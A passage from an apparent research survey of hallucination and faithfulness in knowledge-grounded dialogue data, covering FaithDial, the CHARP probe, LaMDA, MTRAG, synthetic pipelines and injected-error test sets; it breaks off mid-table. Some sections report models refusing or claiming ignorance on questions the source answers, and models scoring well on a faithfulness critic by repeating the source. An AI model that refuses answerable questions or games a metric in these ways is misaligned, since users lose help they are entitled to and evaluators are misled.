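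The training data explained only part of the model's hallucination. After the data was rewritten, hallucination fell from 71.4% to 5.6% in the human replies, but only from 55.8% to 23.2% in T5's. T5 had hallucinated less often than the people it was imitating when trained on the old data, but it did so about four times as often as they did when trained on the new data. Different people judged the two sets of replies, so the ratio is approximate, but T5 clearly still hallucinated after training on almost clean data.

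The experiment also leaves unclear which property of the data matters. The new conversations differ from the old ones in style, in how often the Wizard admits ignorance, and in some of the Seeker's questions. T5 may have become better at staying within its source, or it may mainly have learned to say "I'm a bot" instead of making up a hobby. A human rater would record an improvement in both cases.

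Work on generating text from structured data offers a cleaner test. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used restaurant descriptions that people had written from lists of facts, such as price range and type of food. Up to 40% of the descriptions left out a listed fact or added one. Dušek and colleagues kept the descriptions and had a program correct the lists to match them, so the writers' style stayed the same and mainly the match between input and text changed. For a basic model, the rate of wrong, missing or added facts fell from 15.94% to 0.97%.

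This is a good demonstration that mismatched examples cause errors, but almost all the errors were omissions. Added facts were rare both before the correction (0.06%) and after it (0.20%). When Dušek and colleagues corrected only the lists whose descriptions had added something, the total error rate fell only slightly, to 13.09%. The corrected lists were also more varied than the originals, which may have helped.

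Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated a single property of the training data. They fine-tuned a small model on questions whose answers it already knew, either alone or mixed with an equal number whose answers were new to it. The model then correctly answered 95.8% of a separate set of familiar questions after training on known answers alone, compared with 78.0% after training on the mixture. When they varied the form of the new facts, made-up names resembling real ones lowered accuracy, while random strings had almost no effect. They tested what a model remembers without any source, so the result doesn't carry over to grounded dialogue. But similar experiments could separate the effects of FaithDial's new style from those of its new faithfulness.

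### Which change made the workers faithful?

Why the human replies improved is a different question, and FaithDial can say little about it. The conversations and snippets were the same, which removes the differences in topic and source length that complicated comparisons among the older datasets. Nearly everything else changed at once:

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard's role | Someone eager to discuss the topic | A bot |
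| Content from outside the source | No ban | Banned |
| Copying | Discouraged | Banned, with a software check |
| Text the writer works from | About 61 candidate sentences | One snippet |
| Task | Chat live with a partner | Correct a finished conversation |
| Checks | The partner's rating | Entry test, pilot, feedback and daily review |

Any of these factors could have mattered, and some probably work only together. Unlike CMU-DoG's workers, FaithDial's editors were under a ban that didn't conflict with a request for opinions, and someone read a sample of their work every day.

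Research on other kinds of crowdwork gives some idea of how much checking alone can improve data. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to four ways of writing reading-comprehension questions, aiming for ones that people can answer but models find hard. Asking workers to explain their questions in writing didn't help. Training workers, giving them expert feedback and keeping the best ones did. On questions where all the human answers agreed, a RoBERTa model trailed people by 13.9 points with this treatment, 9.7 when other crowdworkers gave the feedback, and 7.0 without the treatment. FaithDial's emails and daily reviews resemble the expert version, so they may account for much of its quality, whatever the written rules were.

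Studies that vary the instructions alone are rare. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) came closest for a writing task. Ten graduate students wrote questions from the instructions of two existing datasets, with and without the examples in those instructions. For the dataset about how long events last, 68% of the questions followed the pattern "how long" when the students saw examples, and 38% when they didn't. For the other dataset, 32% followed the pattern "what is the name" with examples, and 8% without. The experiment is tiny, but the differences are large, and they suggest that writers imitate examples as much as they follow rules. The frequent use of "did you know" to introduce facts in FaithDial could have spread in this way, though it may also just be a convenient way to turn a snippet into conversation.

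*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) also tried different instructions on the same data, but its workers only marked important parts of existing texts. The effect of editing is a little better documented. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018), workers turned questions and answers into full sentences, which were grammatical and complete 91% of the time when written from scratch and 97% of the time when edited from a program's output. The researchers still used only sentences written from scratch for evaluation, in case editing had biased the others, whereas FaithDial's test set consists largely of edited replies.

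No published study of grounded dialogue seems to change only the annotators' instructions. FaithDial's method would make such a study fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same Wizard of Wikipedia replies to two randomly chosen groups of equally trained editors, and tell only one group that the Wizard is a bot.

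## What models trained on FaithDial ignore, 2023 to 2024

By early 2023, FaithDial's critic flagged almost no replies from the best models trained on the dataset. It had flagged 4.3% of replies from ordinary T5 and 1.4% from T5 with the contrastive loss. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) trained FLAN-T5, a version of T5 already fine-tuned to follow instructions on a large collection of tasks, and got 0.3%. Their method, Elastic Weight Removal, lowered this to 0.1%, or about four of the roughly 3,550 Wizard replies in the test set.

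Part of the drop from 4.3% may come from the decoding method. Dziri and colleagues had sampled at random from the likelier words, while Daheim and colleagues used beam search. No human judges checked the FLAN-T5 replies on FaithDial, and the critic had missed about four in five of T5's hallucinations. Still, the scores suggested that hallucination on this dataset was nearly solved.

### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

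Elastic Weight Removal starts from a model already trained to write replies, with parameters $\theta_0$. The researchers then train a copy of it on hallucinated replies only. For Wizard of Wikipedia, they used the original Wizard replies that FaithDial's workers had labelled as hallucinated. For datasets without such labels, they paired each reply with a source from another example chosen at random, which worked about as well. A source about bread doesn't support a reply about surfing, so a model that learns to produce that reply learns to disregard the source.

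If the copy ends up with parameters $\theta_H$, the difference $\tau = \theta_H - \theta_0$ records what the bad training changed. An earlier method, task arithmetic, simply moves the model in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\tau.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far to go, and it is the same for every parameter. But some parameters probably contribute much more to hallucination than others, and reversing the rest could damage useful skills. Daheim and colleagues therefore weight each parameter by an estimate of its Fisher information:

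$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(u_n \mid \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{K})}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

This is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the replies in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A large value means that a small change to the parameter would strongly affect the model's output. Each parameter gets one value from the ordinary conversations, $f_0$, and another from the hallucinated ones, $f_\tau$. The new parameter is

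$$\theta' = (1-w)\,\theta_0 - w\,\tau, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda_1 f_\tau}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_\tau}.$$

A parameter that matters mostly for ordinary replies has a $w$ near 0 and hardly moves.

The formula also shrinks parameters towards zero, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. If a parameter is 0.50 after ordinary training and 0.52 after training on hallucinations, and $w = 0.01$, its new value is $0.495 - 0.0002 = 0.4948$. Shrinking accounts for 0.005 of the change, and reversing the bad training for only 0.0002. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters by much less than their size, so, at least as printed, the method seems to work mainly by shrinking the parameters that matter most for hallucinated replies.

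Elastic Weight Removal did work on Wizard of Wikipedia, where there was more hallucination to remove. Three graduate students judged 218 examples and found 72.3% of FLAN-T5's replies attributable to the source, 85.5% with control tokens, and 96.8% with both control tokens and Elastic Weight Removal. Cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.50 on a three-point scale, and the replies copied more from the source. Also adding the parameter changes of a model trained on abstractive replies offset some of the copying. That version paraphrased slightly more than plain FLAN-T5, but only 75.1% of its replies were attributable.

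Elastic Weight Removal had little left to improve on FaithDial. Both it and plain task arithmetic reached a near-perfect 0.1% according to the critic, but they differed on Q², another faithfulness metric. Task arithmetic lowered the Q² score from 66.4 to 57.5, while Elastic Weight Removal kept it at 66.4.

### A perfect score without the conversation

Ghaddar and colleagues suspected that the models achieved these scores by neglecting the conversation. They trained GODEL, a model related to T5 with extra pretraining on 551 million dialogues, on FaithDial. They then tested it with parts of the conversation missing, but always gave it the full source.

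| What GODEL could read besides the source | Overlap with the gold reply (BLEU) | Similarity to the source (BERTScore) | Hallucinated (critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 15.5 | 80.5 | 0.3% |
| Last three turns | 15.3 | 79.9 | 0.4% |
| Last two turns | 15.1 | 80.6 | 0.3% |
| Last turn | 14.3 | 81.1 | 0.3% |
| Nothing | 13.1 | 82.1 | 0.0% |

GODEL got its best critic score when it was tested without the conversation, and its replies kept about 85% of their overlap with the gold replies. Another copy, trained without conversations, did about as well when tested the same way. When that copy was given the conversation, the critic flagged 8.4% of its replies. Ghaddar and colleagues suspect that it treated the earlier messages as part of the source.

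They call this an annotation artefact, a regularity that comes from how people produced the data and lets a model succeed without doing the whole task. In FaithDial, the artefact probably starts with the snippet. The original Wizard picked it to suit the conversation, and the editor only had to restate it. Because the Wizard already made the choice that depends most on the conversation, a model can come close to the gold reply by paraphrasing the snippet.

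The workers' instructions may have contributed to this. Dziri and colleagues told workers to make a rewritten reply relevant to the "previous utterance". The paper also mentions coherence with the dialogue history, but the step-by-step questions that workers answered covered only the previous message.

However, if the gold replies rarely depend on what the Seeker said three turns ago, removing those turns would barely affect performance, whether or not the model can use them. To find out whether the models can use the conversation, Ghaddar and colleagues therefore needed examples in which a good reply depends on it.

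### The easy and hard versions of CHARP

They built a test set called CHARP (Conversation History AwaReness Probing) by editing conversations from FaithDial's validation set. It has 2,160 examples, made up of 1,080 conversations that each come in an easy and a hard version. Professional annotators made two main changes:

- They rewrote the source so that it contains two facts in at most 30 words. One answers the Seeker, and the other is a distraction.
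- They rewrote the Seeker's last message. In the hard version, the right answer depends on something from an earlier turn. In the easy version, the last message includes everything the Wizard needs.

Each example was supposed to have only one valid answer. Finding it takes a simple inference, such as working out what "my favorite" refers to or knowing that Paris is in France.

In the original FaithDial conversation behind the bakery example, the Seeker has a sister who bakes, and the Wizard explains, from the snippet, that baking is very old because grains have been a staple food for millennia. In the edited version, the sister bakes for Ladurée in France. According to the new source, France has 34,000 bakeries, while Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. In the hard version, the Seeker wonders whether the sister could work "in a different country with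 great opportunities for bakers".

The gold reply suggests that the sister try moving to Germany. To choose Germany, the Wizard has to look back to the first message to learn that the new country should not be France. Someone who read only the last message and the source would probably recommend France, which has over three times as many bakeries. In the easy version, the Seeker asks about a country "other than France", so the last message is enough.

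FLAN-T5 trained on FaithDial answered the easy version by describing bread and bakeries in Germany. In the hard version, it listed the bakeries of both countries. That reply is faithful to the source, but the Seeker already knows about France and still has to work out the answer.

### What the human judges found

Human annotators sorted the replies into one correct category and six kinds of error. When three of them judged the same 64 examples from each version, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the model. These are the results for two models trained on FaithDial:

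| Type of reply | FLAN-T5, easy | FLAN-T5, hard | GODEL, easy | GODEL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23% | 10% | 21% | 13% |
| Answers, but adds outside information | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Repeats the whole source, distraction included | 49% | 49% | 34% | 36% |
| Claims not to know, though the source has the answer | 3% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
| Repeats only the distraction | 20% | 20% | 32% | 31% |
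| Merges the two facts into something false | 4% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Wrong in some other way | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FaithDial was designed to train models not to bring in outside information, and the models trained on it almost never did. But most of their replies failed to pick the relevant fact.

The rates of correct replies are low partly because the marking is strict. In one conversation about cupcakes and what people put on them, the Seeker asks, "What is the most popular topping?" The source says that pepperoni is the most popular topping for pizza and that cupcakes usually have chocolate icing and sprinkles. FLAN-T5 repeated both facts, which counts as an error even though the reply includes the answer. GODEL mentioned only the pepperoni, which is much worse. If replies that repeat the whole source counted as acceptable, FLAN-T5 would score 59% on the hard version and GODEL 49%.

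FLAN-T5 and GODEL both fail on more than three quarters of the easy examples, where the last message is enough, so most of their failures have nothing to do with remembering earlier turns. The effect of earlier turns is the difference between the two versions, which is 13 points for FLAN-T5 and 8 for GODEL. These results suggest a narrower problem than Ghaddar and colleagues describe when they say the models ignore the conversation.

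The models also can't be ignoring the last message altogether. An easy example and its hard counterpart have the same source and earlier turns, and the researchers generated replies with beam search, which isn't random, so a model that ignored the last message would give identical replies to both. But FLAN-T5's replies claimed ignorance in 3% of the easy examples and 14% of the hard ones. It evidently uses the last message, though often not well enough to choose between two facts.

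### Why the critic cannot detect an irrelevant reply

The critic flagged only 0.6% of GODEL's replies and 1.9% of FLAN-T5's on the hard version, while human judges rejected 87% and 90%. It flagged far more of the gold replies (16.0%).

The critic receives only the source and the reply, but whether a reply is relevant depends on the conversation. Suppose two Seekers each ask where else their sister could work, and the Wizard tells both about Germany's 10,000 bakeries. This helps the Seeker whose sister works in France, but not the one whose sister already works in Germany. The source and reply are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone must be the same too. More training data or a larger classifier would not change this. Q², BERTScore against the source, and the NLI methods have the same limitation.

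A measure of faithfulness need not check whether a reply is relevant. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately let irrelevant replies pass their attribution test, and Dziri and colleagues had people rate cooperativeness separately. Reporting the critic's score alone is a problem, though, because a model can raise it by repeating its source. BLEU, which compares the reply with the gold reply, did little to reveal this. FLAN-T5 scored 22.8 on the easy version of CHARP and 22.0 on the hard one, both well above its 14.6 on the FaithDial conversations they came from. CHARP's gold replies stay close to the source's wording, so a reply that repeats the source shares many words with them.

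The 16.0% for gold replies has two possible explanations. One is that many of these replies use something from the conversation. In the Germany example, the source doesn't mention a sister or suggest that she move, so the critic has some reason to object to the gold reply under FaithDial's strict definition. Ghaddar and colleagues prefer the other explanation, that the critic depends too much on shared words and penalises replies that paraphrase.

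They support this with results from models that were not trained on FaithDial and received only instructions and three examples. The critic flagged these models' replies often, and Ghaddar and colleagues consider its rates misleadingly high, but their own human labels roughly match its totals. On the hard version, the critic flagged 16.3% of replies from Mixtral, an open-weight model, and 22.8% of those from ChatGPT. Human judges put 18% and 25% into the two categories that cover outside information and other severe errors. The totals alone therefore don't show that the critic's rates are too high. They also don't show that it flagged the right replies, and its results on the gold replies suggest that it made mistakes in both directions.

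Another printed example is hard even for people to judge. A Seeker who likes the colour salmon says, "I might just paint my new car in that color." The source says that salmon enhances various items, and that Michelangelo took four years to paint the Sistine Chapel. ChatGPT called salmon a great choice for the car and then mentioned Michelangelo's four years. The critic marked this as a hallucination because the source says nothing about painting a car. The human judges marked it as correct, although it leaves out the relevant fact about salmon and includes the distracting one about Michelangelo. GODEL's reply, "Nice. Did you know Michelangelo took four years to paint the Sistine Chapel?", has much the same content but doesn't compliment the choice of colour.

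GPT-4 Turbo, which saw the whole conversation and the gold reply, agreed with the human categories far better than the critic could.

### Saying "I don't know" when the source has the answer

False claims of ignorance are the error most clearly connected to FaithDial's instructions. Roughly one Wizard reply in six admits ignorance and then presents the snippet anyway, as the instructions required.

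Ghaddar and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on FaithDial. It used the pattern on the question about toppings, replying, "I couldn't say, but I know that pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni." An editor would have had good reason to write this if the source had covered only pizza, but the source's next sentence gives the topping for cupcakes.

To use a fallback reply correctly, a model has to compare the question with the source. This is harder in the hard examples because the key word, such as "cupcakes", appears only in an earlier turn. A model that relies mainly on the last message will find a weaker match and may respond as if the answer were missing. This would explain why false claims of ignorance rise from 3% to 14% for FLAN-T5 and from 7% to 13% for Llama-2-7B.

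In CHARP the answer is always available, so a model that claims ignorance is always wrong. The 2022 test of unanswerable questions could not have revealed this error, because a model that always claimed ignorance would have done well on it.

Similar problems occur when researchers train models to decline questions they can't answer from memory. The training procedure in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) first has the model answer a set of questions, then changes the target to "I don't know" for those it tends to get wrong. The trained model also refuses many questions it could have answered, partly because questions it represents in nearly the same way can have different targets. FaithDial contains similar conflicts, since the same question deserves an answer with one snippet and a fallback reply with another. The snippet determines which reply is right,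 but this only helps a model that reads it closely enough. Nobody has tested whether these conflicts cause the failures of models trained on FaithDial.

### Did FaithDial cause these errors?

Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that models very probably lose the ability to take the conversation into account after training on FaithDial. To test this, they compared Llama-2-7B trained on FaithDial with the same model given only a prompt and three examples. They gave the same prompt to Mixtral and ChatGPT. Each cell gives the easy version first and the hard version second:

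| Type of reply | Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% / 27% | 26% / 13% | 71% / 64% | 66% / 56% |
| Answers, but adds outside information | 0% / 0% | 34% / 37% | 18% / 14% | 18% / 13% |
| Repeats the whole source | 32% / 35% | 12% / 9% | 4% / 7% | 3% / 6% |
| Falsely claims not to know | 7% / 13% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 3% |
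| Repeats only the distraction | 20% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 2% | 0% / 1% |
| Merges the two facts | 4% / 5% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 9% | 5% / 9% |
| Wrong in some other way | 1% / 1% | 21% / 32% | 2% / 4% | 6% / 12% |

The two Llama columns are the fairest comparison, and they don't fit the conclusion well. Training on FaithDial raised the share of correct replies by 10 points on the easy version and 14 on the hard one. The gap between the versions, which reflects only how well the model uses earlier turns, shrank from 13 points to 9. On these figures, training made the model better at the task overall and no worse at using what the Seeker had said earlier.

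The kind of mistake changed a lot. More than half of the prompted Llama's replies contained invented information or were badly wrong. The trained model's replies kept to the source, but often used the wrong part of it or claimed ignorance, which the prompted model's replies never did. These patterns closely match what FaithDial's editors had to write, so the data is a likely cause.

Leaving out replies with outside information or other severe errors makes the results more favourable to Ghaddar and colleagues. Among the remaining replies, the prompted Llama was correct 58% of the time on the easy version and 42% on the hard one, compared with 36% and 27% for the trained model. Perhaps training weakened the model's ability to select a fact, but its greater faithfulness more than made up for this. However, the comparison keeps only 45% and 31% of the prompted model's replies, and those may come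 from the easiest examples.

The researchers also seem to have generated replies differently for the prompted models. They report using beam search for their experiments in general, but for these models they describe random sampling that wasn't restricted to likely words. This probably made the prompted Llama look worse than it was, so some of the 10- and 14-point gains may not come from FaithDial.

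Mixtral and ChatGPT did far better than any model trained on FaithDial, but they are also stronger models. Their scores show that a good model can pass much of this test without special training. Nobody trained Mixtral or ChatGPT on FaithDial, so the scores don't show how that training would affect such a model.

CHARP also differs from FaithDial in a way that affects the trained models most. A FaithDial source is a sentence that someone chose to suit the conversation, and the gold reply is supposed to pass it on, so the training data doesn't teach models to leave facts out. A model that repeats both of CHARP's facts is applying what it learned to a new kind of source. The easy version of CHARP was partly meant to detect this. Ghaddar and colleagues write that poor results on it would suggest that the task had shifted between the training data and CHARP. By that standard, scores of 21% and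 23% point to a shift.

Dialogue models also made poor use of the conversation history before FaithDial. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues damaged the input in ten ways on four datasets, for example by removing or reordering messages and shuffling words. Most of these changes rarely affected the models commonly used at the time. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) found that standard dialogue models don't effectively encode information about the conversation history. The problem was worst in small models trained from scratch and only occasional in large pretrained ones.

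Later models that were not deliberately trained on FaithDial also have trouble with irrelevant facts. *CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models on CHARP's conversations, each with six possible replies, and counted a model as correct if it assigned the highest probability to the gold reply. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 17% for random guessing. Every model's most common mistake was to prefer the irrelevant fact from the source. Qwen2.5-72B did this in 33% of the hard examples, and the basic version of Llama-2-7B did so in 61%.

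This method doesn't measure what a model would write. In the earlier experiment, the prompted Llama-2-7B never replied with the distraction alone, and 64% of Mixtral's replies to the hard version were correct. With this method, a Mixtral model ranked the gold reply first in only 46% to 50% of the hard examples. Still, the results make it less likely that models' tendency to favor irrelevant facts began with FaithDial's editors.

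Two further experiments would help settle the question. The first is to train a model on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, with the same snippets, and test it on CHARP. If it were distracted just as often, FaithDial's editing would not be the cause. The second is to add an irrelevant sentence to each snippet in FaithDial's training data and leave the gold replies unchanged. The models would then have examples of replies that leave something out, and any remaining errors would be better evidence that they can't follow a conversation.

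## Grounded dialogue data made with language models, 2022 to 2026

FaithDial's workers corrected replies that people had written. Google was already paying workers to correct a model's replies instead. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of chat models with up to 137 billion parameters, which they trained partly on 4,000 conversations (about 40,000 turns) that workers had checked and edited. For each reply from the model, a worker went through these steps:

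1. Decide whether the reply makes a claim that might need a source, whether the claim is about anything other than the persona the model has made up, and whether it goes beyond common sense. If any answer is no, the reply stands.
2. Otherwise, type queries into a tool that combines a search engine, a calculator and a translator.
3. Rewrite the reply to fit the results, and add a web address if they come from the open web.

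The model learned to imitate the queries and the rewriting. In one example, its draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the target reply changes the age to 35.

A Wizard chose a sentence and then wrote a reply based on it, whereas LaMDA's workers started from a finished claim and looked for support. The automatic labels for Topical-Chat also started from finished text, but LaMDA's workers could change a reply when they found no support for it. Their method also produces corrections of the model's own mistakes, which human-written conversations can't provide.

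The persona rule in step 1 is much looser than FaithDial's. Thoppilan and colleagues give "I baked three cakes last week" as an example of a claim that needs no source, and "I absolutely love to surf" would not have needed one either.

They also asked workers to write replies from scratch, with and without the search tool. People made well-supported claims more often when they had the tool. The trained model gave sourced information more often than people without the tool, but much less often than people with it. The workers had little training and no incentive to write well, so the human baseline is weak. Still, the comparison suggests that looking things up while writing matters a lot for both people and models.

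### Repairing a live system's replies

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) at IBM used a similar method to build a test set, *MTRAG*. Professional annotators talked to a working system that searched a document collection and answered from what it found. The collections were Wikipedia pages, financial forum posts, government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

The annotator typed a question, a search engine returned passages, and the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B drafted a reply. The annotator then corrected both the set of passages and the reply before asking the next question. The instructions warned that "the agent is a bot and the answers may be wrong", and defined correctness by the passages. A good reply had to be appropriate, natural, complete and faithful, meaning supported by the passages or by earlier turns. FaithDial, by contrast, does not count the conversation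 as a source.

The result is 110 conversations with 842 replies. Annotators changed 92% of the replies, and a round of review raised that to about 95%. Reviewers could also correct replies, but not questions or passages, because later turns depended on them.

Almost every draft needed repair. The overlap between drafts and final replies, measured by ROUGE-L, was 60.7 out of 100. Katsis and colleagues present this as a sign of heavy repair, but it also means that a good deal of Mixtral's wording survived. The follow-up test set *MTRAG-UN* (2026) acknowledges that its conversations are likely biased towards its few annotators, its search engine and the Mixtral model that wrote the first drafts.

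Repair can also leave mistakes in. In one printed conversation, the user asks how many films the comic-book character Doctor Strange appears in. The final reply lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* among the films, but the passage only says that he appeared regularly in it "under J. Michael Straczynski", who wrote the comic. Mixtral's draft isn't printed, so the mistake could have come from Mixtral or the annotator. In a comparison on 152 questions, judges still preferred the repaired replies to those of two leading models of 2024 and rated the repaired ones more faithful.

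### Prompts in place of instructions

*Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation* (Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2024), also from IBM, then replaced people with Mixtral 8x7B, which wrote both sides of the conversation to create training data for smaller models.

The process begins with a document and a type of question: direct, comparative, aggregate (which combines several pieces of information) or unanswerable. Mixtral writes a question of that type, a search engine retrieves passages for the question, and Mixtral uses them to answer it. Mixtral then writes the user's next message, which can be a follow-up, a request for clarification or a correction, and the search engine adds any new passages it finds. At the end, Mixtral checks each answer, and the pipeline discards the answers it labels incorrect.

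The prompts replace many of the instructions once given to crowdworkers. They assign the roles and forbid any facts "not found in the documents", much like the rule in CMU-DoG. They also require steps that would have been tedious to ask of a person on every turn. After the question, Mixtral has to explain where the answer can be found, write the answer, check that it agrees with the explanation, and copy the sentences that support it.

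Prompts also give researchers more control over the mix of questions. Wizard of Wikipedia's designers couldn't do much about Apprentices who rarely asked anything. Lee and colleagues could prompt Mixtral for a particular type of question, though the prompt had to be written carefully. When they gave it three examples of a type and no reasoning steps, only 5% of its questions were of that type. With reasoning steps and no examples, more than 90% were. The students in Parmar and colleagues' experiment had followed their examples much more readily than Mixtral did.

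Here the ban on outside facts doesn't conflict with a request to be entertaining, but it still didn't fully work. Trained annotators judged 712 turns and found that 73.1% of the replies were correct, and 83.6% of those to answerable questions.

About 220 of the judgements concerned questions that the documents could not answer, and the published percentages imply that the reply was judged correct in only about 28 of those. The correct reply to these questions was to say that the information wasn't there, so Mixtral seems to have answered most of them anyway.

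Even the 73.1% figure probably overstates faithfulness. Under their instructions, annotators accepted extra information in a correct answer as long as it did not contradict the main point, so a reply could include an unsupported detail and still pass.

### What simulated users leave out

When a model generates a question from a passage, the passage usually contains the answer. FaithDial's editors sometimes edited the Seeker's messages to fit the passage in the same way. Comparing MTRAG with its second version, MTRAG-S, can show how much this matters. Katsis and colleagues made MTRAG-S from the same document collections by extending Lee and colleagues' method and using a larger Mixtral model.

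| | People with a live system | Models only |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Different passages per conversation | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Words per question | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Words per reply | 97.2 | 72.4 |

The simulated users wrote longer questions and stayed within a much smaller part of the collection. Katsis and colleagues capped these conversations at eight turns because longer ones led to repetitive questions and more hallucinated replies.

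Five models then answered questions from both sets. Their automatic faithfulness scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 on the human conversations and from 0.79 to 0.85 on the synthetic ones. Katsis and colleagues leave open the possibilities that simulated users ask easier questions and that the scoring method favours something about the synthetic text. Either way, a developer who tested a system only on synthetic conversations would probably overestimate how faithful it is with human users.

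Lee and colleagues' annotators rated 95.6% of the longer dialogues as diverse, but the criterion was whether the turns within one dialogue differed from each other. A dataset could easily meet it and still have thousands of dialogues in the same style.

Models trained on the data also adopt its style. On one test set, Llama-2-13B's replies averaged 13.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) after training on the human data and 31.2 after training on the synthetic data. Annotators usually preferred the replies of models trained on synthetic data, but they compared whole replies, so their preference could partly be for longer answers.

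### Making questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions are the hardest part of these pipelines. They are important in the training data because a model without examples of correct refusals is unlikely to learn to produce them.

To generate unanswerable questions, Lee and colleagues prompt Mixtral to imagine a paragraph on a related subject that the documents are unlikely to contain, and then to ask a question about it. This works only if the documents lack the answer. When Katsis and colleagues tried to generate unanswerable questions, the model often produced ones with at least a partial answer. Lee and colleagues point out that using a search engine makes the task harder, because it retrieves passages after the question is written, so nobody knows in advance whether the question will be answerable.

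Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *ChatQA*, took the opposite approach and removed the answer from the document. ChatQA is a family of question-answering models from NVIDIA. Its human training data consists of 7,000 conversations, each written by one annotator who played both the user and the agent. The annotators also marked every part of the document relevant to each question. Liu and colleagues deleted the marked text to create 1,500 examples with unanswerable questions, and used a fixed apology as the target reply.

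They also had GPT-3.5 write 7,000 conversations. These had no marks, so a program estimated which text to delete. It split the document into chunks and removed those that contained more than half of the answer's four-word sequences. It kept the example only if each remaining chunk contained less than a tenth of those sequences.

Averaged over ten test datasets, the two kinds of training data gave almost identical scores, 54.14 for human and 54.08 for synthetic. But they produced very different behaviour on questions without an answer. The figures below are for a 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets, QuAC and DoQA:

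| Training conversations | QuAC: refuses when there is no answer | QuAC: answers when there is one | DoQA: refuses when there is no answer | DoQA: answers when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 77.66% | 83.85% | 68.81% | 78.67% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 55.38% | 90.42% | 45.09% | 88.45% |

The model trained on human data refused more often overall, including on questions it should have answered. But it gained much more on the unanswerable questions than it lost on the others, so the difference was not just a general increase in refusals. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the better quality of the human annotations.

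A more specific reason may be the deletion rule, which accepts an example only if nothing left in the document resembles the answer. The model may therefore learn to refuse only when the source is obviously irrelevant. A person who deletes just the relevant sentence leaves the surrounding discussion in place, and real unanswerable questions often have a source that discusses the topic without giving the answer.

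Adding more refusals to the training data helped only up to a point. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of human-made unanswerable examples from 1,000 to 2,500, average accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions peaked at 77.25% with 1,500 examples and was 75.87% with 2,500.

Lee and colleagues tested their quality filter by comparing models trained on all the synthetic data with models trained only on the answers Mixtral had judged correct. On answerable questions from OR-QuAC, a dataset where the system has to search for its passages, filtering raised Llama-2-13B's word-overlap score from 0.153 to 0.225. But the filtered set also left out every unanswerable question, so part of the gain could come from the model no longer refusing to answer.

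The results on unanswerable questions fit this explanation. On one test set, a model scored 0.468 when trained on the full synthetic data, 0.036 when trained on the filtered data, and 0.799 when trained on human data. The gap between synthetic and human data is partly an artefact, because the score compares the model's wording with a fixed refusal sentence, so a correct refusal in other words scores badly. The drop after filtering is too large to dismiss as an artefact.

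Their other ablation had a clearer design and a smaller effect. Training on conversations that used a search engine instead of a single document raised the OR-QuAC score from 0.283 to 0.302 for Llama-2-13B and from 0.272 to 0.282 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Adding hallucinations on purpose

Researchers who want to test hallucination detectors need unfaithful replies as well as faithful ones. FaithDial had a large supply of human ones. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, manufactured them for conversations about Korean finance:

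1. GPT-4o plays the user. It picks a question from an existing collection of questions about official documents, usually one related to the conversation so far, and rewrites it in a conversational form, with pronouns and omissions. Later in the conversation it sometimes asks the assistant to confirm something from an earlier turn.
2. A second copy of GPT-4o plays the assistant. It receives the passage that contains the answer and the exact words that support it.
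3. A program surrounds that passage with others that a search might return. For unanswerable turns, it uses only passages that are similar to the question but lack the answer. A model checks each one in two ways, and people then check the selection.
4. A language model grades the finished conversation on five criteria, and the pipeline drops those that fall short. About three quarters survive.
5. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash inserts one error of a set type with as few changed words as possible. It might alter an interest rate, drop the word "only" or add an invented condition.

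The program creates two of the error types without writing new replies. For an answer that should have been a refusal, it keeps the original reply and replaces the passages with ones that don't support it. For a wrongful refusal, it replaces a good reply with a fixed refusal sentence. Four annotators, two of them financial experts, reviewed the test set, which has 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated examples.

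The errors in the test set may differ from the ones models make on their own, so Cho and colleagues checked in two ways. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reply freely to the 404 faithful examples, and a third model identified 282 hallucinations in the 808 replies. They also obtained figures for 224 hallucinations that experts had confirmed in a working financial chatbot. The distribution of errors in the test set can be calculated from the published results.

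| Type of error | Injected (404) | Two models replying freely (282) | Working chatbot (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages or the conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
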